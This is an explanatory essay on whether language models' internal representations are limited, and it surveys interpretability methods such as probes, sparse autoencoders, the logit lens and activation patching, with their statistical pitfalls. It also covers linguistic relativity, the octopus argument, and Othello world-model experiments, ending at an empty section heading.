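# Representation limits in language models and how interpretability bears on them

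## What would it mean for a language model's representations to be limited?

A language model is a neural network, a program that chains together many simple numerical operations. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. In between, the model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals and try to work out what those vectors represent. Any limit on what the vectors can represent would also limit what the model can do, and people have proposed such limits for different reasons. Some point out that the model has only processed text, perhaps only English text. Others point to the length of the vectors, the fixed list of words from which the model must compose its output, or the small number of steps it can take before it has to write something.

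### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. If each of the five words is one token, the model looks up five vectors, called embeddings. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width, typically in the thousands for a large model. At this stage, the vector for "keys" is the same as it would be in a sentence about a piano.

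Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position the embedding starts off a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

x₍ₗ₊₁₎ = x₍ₗ₎ + u₍ₗ₎

Here x₍ₗ₎ is the residual stream at one position before layer l, and u₍ₗ₎ is the update that the layer computes. Part of the update comes from attention, which combines information from this position and earlier ones, giving more weight to the positions that matter more in context. The rest comes from a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. In the example, attention can carry the information that the subject is plural from the position of "keys" to that of "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb.

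After the last layer comes the output layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row wᵢ with the final vector x at the last position to get a score, sᵢ = wᵢ · x, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one prediction. To write a longer text, the software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it, and runs another forward pass on the result.

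Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers should mean, so researchers have to discover after training what the residual stream carries. Engineers start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine what each layer computes). As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters after each prediction to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. Chatbot developers then train the model further on example conversations and human preferences.

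### Information and use

People who build language models often use "representation" for any internal pattern that correlates with something in the input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a stricter definition drawn from philosophical theories of mental content. Their information condition requires that the pattern reliably carry information about what it supposedly represents. Their use condition requires that this information guide the system's later processing, so that changing the pattern would change the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the pattern represents.

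The information condition alone is too easy to meet. The five embeddings of "The keys to the cabinet" together determine whether the subject is plural, even before the model has worked this out. A vector can also contain information that no later layer uses. Researchers therefore test whether a probe (a small classifier) can read "plural" from the vectors, and whether an intervention (a deliberate change to those vectors) alters the verb. For grammatical number, both tests come out positive. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing number information from a model's vectors directly damaged its subject–verb agreement.

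They also require that a representation be able to be wrong. Suppose a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Its vectors may have misrepresented the subject as singular, or they may have correctly encoded it as plural and the later layers failed to use that information. Researchers can provisionally tell these apart by reading the encoded grammatical number and then correcting it to see whether the right verb follows. A full account of error must also explain the pattern's function, and Millière and Buckner base that explanation on training, which selects internal states for their contribution to the task.

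When studying limits, it helps to define a representation as a pattern in a model's internal vectors that carries information about something and that later computation can use, even if it doesn't always do so. If constant use were required, a model that used the subject's grammatical number in one task and ignored it in another would gain and lose the representation as the task changed. A feature is one property that a model represents, such as "the subject is plural". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, measuring how strongly it is present by how far the vector extends in that direction.

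### Expressive, learning and usage limits

"The model cannot represent X" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

An *expressive limit* is something that a given architecture cannot represent or compute with any setting of its weights. Showing that such a limit exists requires a mathematical argument about the architecture. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, provides such proofs for transformers. A claimed limit is refuted by a single set of weights that represents or computes what was said to be impossible.

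A model has a *learning limit* when its architecture could represent something but training does not produce that representation. This is easily mistaken for an expressive limit, as seems to have happened in a case Millière and Buckner describe. Researchers trained transformers on artificial sentences in which prepositional phrases modified only objects, then tested them on sentences where such phrases modified the subject. The models failed almost completely. Later work traced much of the failure to accidents in the training data, such as a chance correlation between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers removed these accidents without changing the meaning of the examples, standard transformers improved significantly, so the architecture could not have been what prevented those successes.

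A model has a *usage limit* when it encodes something but does not use it for a task that needs it. Syllogisms are a plausible example. According to Millière and Buckner, there is evidence that language models form a general mechanism for judging whether a conclusion follows, whatever the subject matter, and that knowledge about the world encoded elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism when the two conflict. A wrong answer to a syllogism therefore does not show that the model lacks the mechanism.

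The three limits can look identical from a model's outputs, since each leads to wrong answers, but they need different fixes. An expressive limit needs a different architecture or a different way of running the model, and a learning limit needs different training. A better prompt may be enough to get around a usage limit.

Limits of these kinds can come from four sources. The first is the training text, which causes learning limits because a model cannot learn a distinction that leaves no trace in the text. The fact that training rewards next-token prediction proves much less. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing more sophisticated. The second source is width. A vector of d numbers allows at most d directions at right angles to one another, though a model can represent more than d features by using directions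 that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. The third is the output vocabulary. The model computes the scores for a hundred thousand tokens from a single vector of a few thousand numbers, so it cannot produce some combinations of scores. The fourth is depth, the number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another within a forward pass. A model that needs more steps must write intermediate results as text and read them back in.

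Engineers choose a language model's width, vocabulary and depth before training starts, so these choices can limit what the model can express. They can also make something hard to learn without making it impossible.

### The older idea that language bounds thought

Long before anyone suspected that a model's training language confines its concepts, similar claims were made about people. The line most often quoted is remark 5.6 of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922): "The limits of my language mean the limits of my world." The remarks that follow it concern logic, which Wittgenstein says "fills the world", and solipsism, the view that only one's own mind is certain to exist. They don't depend on the vocabulary of any one national language, although 5.6 quoted alone can sound like a claim that speakers of English and speakers of Russian live in different worlds. In the preface,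 Wittgenstein says the book will draw a limit "not to thinking, but to the expression of thoughts", because drawing a limit to thinking would require thinking on both sides of it. The remark therefore doesn't support the idea that people who lack a word also lack the concept.

That idea belongs to linguistic relativity, or the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, named after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. The strong form holds that language *determines* thought, and the weak form that language influences thought in ways a speaker may be able to override. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Whorfianism*, critics commonly dismiss the strong form as implausible and the weak form as banal, because language obviously has some influence on thought. The entry recommends making the claims more specific. A testable version names a feature that is obligatory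 in one language and optional in another, and a psychological effect that supposedly goes with speaking the first language. The effect may be slight and easy to suppress. Even for these more careful claims, the entry says it is hard to name studies that meet all the desired criteria.

Linguists today tend to see a spectrum of relativist claims. Sampson's review (2025) of *Linguistic Relativity*, a book by Jeffry Pelletier and Ryan Nefdt, describes a range from "minor" relativism, such as small effects of colour words on telling shades apart, to "grand" relativism, such as Orwell's Newspeak, a language designed to make dissent unthinkable. Pelletier and Nefdt consider minor relativism well supported but fairly trivial. Sampson writes that the strongest form "seems obviously wrong" and offers Einstein as the counterexample. German has much the same structures as the languages in which Newton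 wrote, yet Einstein still replaced Newton's concepts of space and time.

Even some of the minor effects have not held up well. One well-known study reported that German speakers, for whom "key" is masculine, described keys as hard and jagged, while Spanish speakers, for whom it is feminine, called them elegant and fragile. Two attempts to replicate it failed. In *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, Kann (2019) looked for the same effect in large bodies of text in nine languages. After removing the grammatical endings that reveal gender, Kann found no sign that a noun's gender affects which words it appears with.

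### Russian blues

The best-known evidence comes from colour. Russian has no everyday word for all of blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboj* (light blue) and *sinij* (dark blue). Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues timed how fast Russian and English speakers could pick which of two blue squares matched a target (*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, 2007). Russian speakers were faster when the two squares fell on opposite sides of the *goluboj*/*sinij* border than when both fell on the same side. English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed a string of digits, which suggests that it depended on having the words available at that moment.

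A re-test casts doubt on the speed effect. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, used the same tasks with more trials per colour pair and found no speed advantage at the border in either of two experiments. In the second, with 20 Russian speakers, removing the border from the statistical model of response times did not detectably change the model's fit. They suspect that the original result arose because darker blues are harder to tell apart on a light background. The Russian group in 2007 was also some 180 milliseconds slower overall, which could have exaggerated the delay on dark pairs. Martinovic and colleagues did find a somewhat sharper switch from one category to the other when Russian speakers sorted the shades.

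A simulation suggests how labels could have such an effect. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) built networks that imitate twelve areas of the human cortex and exposed them to two shades of blue. They then taught some copies one label for both shades and other copies a label for each. The two shades produced similar activity in the networks that learned a shared label and distinct activity in those that learned separate labels. The difference arose from shifts in which simulated neurons responded to both shades and which to only one. These networks receive visual input, which a model trained only on text does not, so the result bears on human speakers more than on language models.

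Asking a model trained only on English for the Russian words *goluboj* (light blue) and *sinij* (dark blue) would not show whether it can represent the difference between them. The words were not in its training data, but most English speakers don't know them either and can still see that the sky at noon and a naval uniform are different colours.

If the claim is about an expressive limit, it means that no weights would let this architecture represent the difference between the two shades. Training on English is then irrelevant, because the training text doesn't affect which weights are possible. Supporting the claim would take a proof, which seems hard to construct because distinguishing two shades needs little more than one direction in the residual stream. The claim would be refuted by a model of the same design, trained on Russian, that used an internal difference between the shades to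 choose correctly between the two words. The output vocabulary isn't an obstacle either, since a model with no token for *goluboj* can write "light blue" in two tokens.

The claim is more interesting as one about what a model can learn, though the strong version still looks unlikely. English text often uses "navy", "sky blue" and "pale blue", so it does contain traces of the distinction. But an English writer can simply say "blue", while a Russian writer who mentions a blue car has to pick a shade, which gives a model in training another prediction to learn from. An English-trained model should therefore still draw the distinction, though perhaps less sharply. To test this, researchers could train two models of the same design, one on English text and one on an equal amount of Russian, with stray Russian filtered out of the English. They would give both models passages that imply a shade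 without naming it, then check whether the internal vectors differ and whether that difference affects the models' predictions. They would also have to rule out differences in subject matter, because Russian and English texts discuss different things. If a probe found no distinction in the English model, the model might still represent it in a way that probe couldn't detect.

The remaining possibility is a usage limit, where the English-trained model encodes the two shades differently but doesn't use the difference when a task requires it. For example, given a description of one shirt the colour of a clear noon sky and another the colour of a naval uniform, it might answer that the shirts match because both are blue. To support this reading, researchers would have to find the difference in the model's vectors on those same inputs, then show that strengthening it, or mentioning shade in the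 prompt, makes the model answer correctly.

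## How do researchers find out what a model represents?

To compare how an English-trained and a Russian-trained model handle shades of blue, researchers would need a way to get from thousands of numbers to a statement like "this vector encodes light blue". Interpretability researchers mostly use four tools for this. Probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens read a model's vectors without changing them, while interventions change the vectors to see what happens to the output. All four can mislead, and several can produce convincing results even on a network that has learned nothing.

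### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They collect a few thousand unfinished sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", label each one singular or plural, and run them through the model. For each sentence they save the residual stream at the last token after, say, the twelfth layer. Then they train a probe on the saved vectors and labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score from each vector x,

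s = w · x + b

and predicts "plural" when s is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible.

The result is an accuracy score, which should be measured on sentences the probe wasn't trained on. If the score is high, the property is *decodable*, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the vectors. A low score is harder to interpret, and showing that a model lacks a concept is a separate problem.

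### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only a large stock of vectors from one layer, which researchers collect while the model processes ordinary text. An encoder turns each vector x into a much longer list of numbers z₁, …, zₘ, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions dⱼ:

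x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared error favours an accurate copy, and the sum weighted by λ favours using few directions at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such networks on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide. Each autoencoder learned 73,728 directions.

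To find out what a direction stands for, researchers look at the passages where its z is largest and write a description, such as "legal terminology". Usually they have another language model do this. If the description predicts where else the direction is active, they count it as an interpretable feature. A good set of such features shows that people can make sense of the layer's vectors as sums of a few directions. It doesn't show that the model computes with the same directions. (Natural language autoencoders, a recent alternative, describe a whole vector in a passage of text.)

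### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no training, because it reuses the model's own output layer. The final vector x equals the vector before layer l plus every update from there on:

x = x₍ₗ₎ + u₍ₗ₎ + u₍ₗ₊₁₎ + … + u₍L₎

where L is the last layer. The logit lens leaves out the updates and feeds x₍ₗ₎ straight into the output layer, which gives a score sᵢ = wᵢ · x₍ₗ₎ for each token i. (Real models also rescale the vector first.) Researchers get a ranking of tokens for every layer, as if the model had to answer early. After "The Colosseum is in", for example, "Rome" might reach the top of the ranking several layers before the end. That would show that the vector already points towards the output layer's row for "Rome".

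The method assumes that middle layers encode tokens the same way the last layer does, but in some models they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the method's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, and therefore adds a small learned correction for each layer. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, also picks up tokens that the model is disposed to produce later. All these lenses give their readings in tokens, so they can easily miss a property that no token names.

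### From decodable to used

A probe may decode information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes then tested the networks for tense on separate sentences. They were right 78 to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When networks started from random embeddings instead, the probes were right only 60 to 63% of the time. The networks were small and their design predates the transformer, but the argument does not depend on the design.

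Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its internal vectors by changing those vectors and observing the output. In the most common method, activation patching, they copy vectors from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its vectors. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched vector carried information about the landmark that later layers used. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where that information affects the output.

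The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences about a location, so patching between them can't show how the model represents English. To study that, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

The direction of copying also affects what the test shows. Copying a vector from a run with the right answer into one with a corrupted prompt tests whether that vector is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted vector into a good run tests whether the original was *necessary*. Suppose two components both carry the answer and either one is enough. Restoring one fixes the output, but corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who only tried corrupting them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in real models, where backup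 components compensate when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If both components are needed, the problem is reversed, because restoring one alone doesn't fix the output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, in some idealised networks, patching one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between sites.

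Even so, interventions catch errors that probes miss. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes read spatial information almost perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that process both text and images. Changing the vectors along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that a probe relied on to classify statements as true or false. Removing some of those features changed the model's own answers, while removing the others, which mattered only to the probe, mostly changed the probe's reading.

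### When a perfect score means nothing

A linear probe can also find a property that isn't there. Suppose a model's vectors have 4,096 entries and researchers have labelled 2,000 sentences. They stack the vectors into a matrix X with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and write the labels as a list y, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The probe fits every label if it finds weights w such that

Xw = y

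This is a system of 2,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for any y, such as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The probe would have reached 100% on its training data even if the researchers had assigned the labels by flipping a coin, so a perfect training score provides no evidence about grammatical number.

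Adding examples helps only slowly. Cover's theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states in exact form, counts how many ways of labelling m points in n dimensions a linear probe without a constant can fit, provided the points have no special alignment:

2 · Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ C(m − 1, k)

Here C(m − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m − 1. For m up to n, the sum is 2ᵐ, the number of possible labellings. At m = 2n it is half that number, so with 8,192 sentences, labels assigned by coin flip would still have an even chance of a perfect fit. In practice, *RAPTOR* (2026) found that a linear classifier could fit the training labels without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

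Held-out data solves this problem, since a probe that has memorised coin flips will be right only about half the time on new sentences. But a probe can still do well on new sentences by memorising words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that detects the word "cabinet" and labels it a noun will usually be right, even if the vector encodes nothing about nouns in general.

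Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assigned every word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these meaningless tags from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. The only way to succeed is to learn which word goes with which tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

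| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags alone, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

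Some researchers doubt that selectivity is the right measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves remembering a great deal about individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection that seems more serious. When its experiments replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, and subtracting it can remove some of what researchers wanted to measure.

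### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It collects cases in which methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probes, sparse autoencoders, and feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They also include two causal methods: circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of components that carry out a task, and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps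 of a proposed algorithm.

The paper's basic remedy is to run the whole analysis on B copies of the network with randomised weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe. The first predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small research model. The random copies of this model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained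 layers scored clearly higher than the random ones.

A probe can recover a review's sentiment from a random network because even random embeddings give each word its own vector. An average over the review still records roughly which words it contained, and "awful" is a strong hint. According to the paper, much part-of-speech information also survives a pass through random layers. The test checks only whether training put the information there, so a probe that fails it may still have found real information, which the model may even use.

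Baselines differ in what they test, and some are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that every concept it tested easily passed a comparison with shuffled labels. The concepts varied smoothly in space, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so the comparison mainly detected smoothness.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same worry. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the trained and random models got similar interpretability scores. The features did differ in a way that the usual scores don't measure. In random models, each feature tended to respond to only one or a few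 tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data. They built each vector of 100 numbers from about 20 of 3,200 known features, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the vectors. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's vectors reasonably well with the wrong features.

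*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should then report their uncertainty and compare the result with suitable random networks. Much of this takes little compute. Twenty random copies of the network are enough to get p below 0.05, and some baselines need only a random rotation of the vectors at one layer.

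The harder part of the proposal is dealing with incompatible explanations that fit equally well. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes A and B and outputs 1 if either node is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that the computation runs through A. Another switches off A and concludes that it runs through B. The two explanations are equally simple, so researchers can't choose between them by simplicity. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the B-only explanation, and the matching test on B rules out the A-only one. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. They can start comparing with random networks now, but they have no general method for ensuring that an explanation is unique.

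### Running the probe backwards

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address a different weakness, which is that probe scores for different properties aren't on the same scale. In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, their ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher score for speakers doesn't mean that the model's vectors are more about speakers than about sounds.

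Their *encoding probe* reverses the direction. It takes known properties as input, such as the speaker, the sounds, the words and the grammar, and uses linear regression to predict the model's internal vector. The score is the share of variance in the vectors that the prediction leaves unexplained, UV. To measure what a property F contributes, they leave it out, refit the regression and calculate

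contribution of F = UV(without F) − UV(with everything)

On this measure, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity in the standard wav2vec2 model, although speakers were easier to decode. Decodability and contribution differed most in a version trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but the regression explained almost as much variance without the sounds and almost none without the speaker.

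The method also helps with correlated properties, such as a word and its part of speech. If grammar were decodable only because words are, leaving grammar out of a regression that still included the words would not worsen the fit. In BERT the fit did get worse, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that the model encodes syntax beyond word identity. However, their syntactic properties included a word's position and the length of the sentence, which may account for some of the effect.

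The encoding probe measures how much of the vector a property accounts for, rather than whether the property is present. It still doesn't show whether the model uses the property, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A property could account for a tiny share of the variance and still determine the output.

### How far causal tests and agreement help

Defenders of interpretability can reply that careful researchers rarely base a claim on one probe. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a procedure in which sparse autoencoders and similar tools are used only to find candidate representations. Researchers then intervene to see which candidates affect behaviour, and check whether the results hold under rephrased prompts and other changes. This rules out many false positives. For example, a sentiment probe may work on a random network, but the network has no sensible behaviour for an intervention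 to change.

This reply holds only if the intervention is simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether Pythia models follow a particular two-step algorithm to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They trained a function that re-expresses the model's vectors in new coordinates, and assigned some of those coordinates to the algorithm's first step. They then swapped these coordinates between two sentences and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible non-linear function, the outputs matched the prediction on 100% of held-out sentences, even in random models that cannot do the task, because the function had enough freedom to create the effect by itself. With linear functions, the match was close to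 perfect only in the fully trained model. Causal tests of this kind therefore depend on assuming that models encode information in a simple way, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information isn't encoded that way.

Even a simple intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them. On a benchmark for making targeted changes to a model's knowledge, these scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Their interpretability scores were 0.87 against 0.90, though in the baseline that came closest on interpretability, training could still turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees. But if a partly random list of features supports edits just as well, a successful edit is weak evidence that the list is the right one. Failed interventions can also mislead. *Refit the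 Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot show whether a model needs a property, because a new probe may find the property elsewhere in the vector.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several ways of estimating how much each autoencoder feature contributes to a result, then checked the estimates against the effects of direct interventions. How closely the estimates matched one another did not predict how closely they matched the measured effects. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons, as with the evidence on grammatical number. A probe might succeed by memorising words, but that would not explain why erasing number information damages subject–verb agreement.

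## Can a model learn about the world from text alone?

Grammatical number is part of language, so it is not very surprising that a model can learn it from text. But a model trained only on text has never encountered things outside language, such as the location of Rome or the smell of a rose, and some researchers think it therefore cannot learn about them. If they are right, this limit on a model's representations would be more basic than any other, because neither a wider network nor more text would remove it.

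### The octopus argument

The best-known version comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They call *form* anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. Intents are about things outside language, since someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window open. The argument then goes as follows:

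1. Meaning links form to something that is not language.
2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the link.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets.

A thought experiment supports step 3. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. It handles small talk well, but when the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reuse replies to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.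 The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "sticks" refer to.

The story claims both that the octopus couldn't recognise a coconut if it saw one and that it couldn't give useful advice about a new problem. The second claim is now much less plausible for language models. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. This doesn't refute the argument, because these chatbots have also trained on more than text. But the argument now rests mainly on reference, that is, on whether anything in a model connects the word "coconut" to coconuts.

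Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs or outputs. They consider it absurd to expect this model to run a program correctly, because the training data don't include what programs do. But they concede that real code contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. A model that could recognise these tests would have some grounding, meaning some connection between form and what it is about.

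In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a system could learn from such clues, which they call assertions. An example is a line of code that checks whether two expressions are equal. They proved that assertions allow a system to learn which expressions are equivalent if the language is strongly transparent, which roughly means that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For some languages in which context matters, no amount of text is enough. Experiments in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) are consistent with this. Models trained only on expressions from a transparent logical language could evaluate and compare them, but did substantially worse when the language was no longer transparent. The positive result doesn't apply to English, which is full of words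 like "here" and "it" whose reference depends on context, but it shows that step 3 is not true of every language.

### How the world gets into text

Some philosophers reject step 1. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states. On that view, a model can learn important parts of words' meanings from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words must refer to things, but argue that a language model can meet the conditions for reference without a body.

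A more empirical reply targets step 3. People write about the world, so facts about the world affect which words appear together, and a model that predicts text well has to pick up on these patterns. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this works for the months of the year. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, with December as close to January as June is to July. In a 12-by-12 table of frequencies with this property, the main patterns of variation are waves around the year. The two leading coordinates of month k are therefore

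(cos 2πk/12, sin 2πk/12)

which places the months on a circle in calendar order. Language models' internal vectors contain this circle. It also persists in word vectors computed without any of the sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable, here presumably the time of year, which also affects how often the months appear with many other words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that puts musical chords on the circle of fifths.

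The circle captures how the months relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill count these relations as part of what "January" means, while Bender and Koller consider them only a reflection of meaning, because nothing in the circle connects the word to an actual January. Measuring the circle more precisely won't settle this disagreement, but experiments can determine how much of the world's structure a model recovers and whether the model uses that structure.

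### Board games

The clearest early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players flip their opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and trained a new model, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

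They then tried to read the board from the model's vectors. A small neural network used as a probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a model with random weights. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, because the model encodes that rather than whether the disc is black or white.

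Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted its vectors until the probe read a different state for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. So the model represents the board in the strict sense, because its vectors carry the information and later layers use it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learn the board's layout.

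These results refute the idea that predicting sequences can only produce surface correlations. They are weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text, because a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly and contains no mistakes, while newspapers leave out most of what happens and get some of the rest wrong.

### Maps and dates

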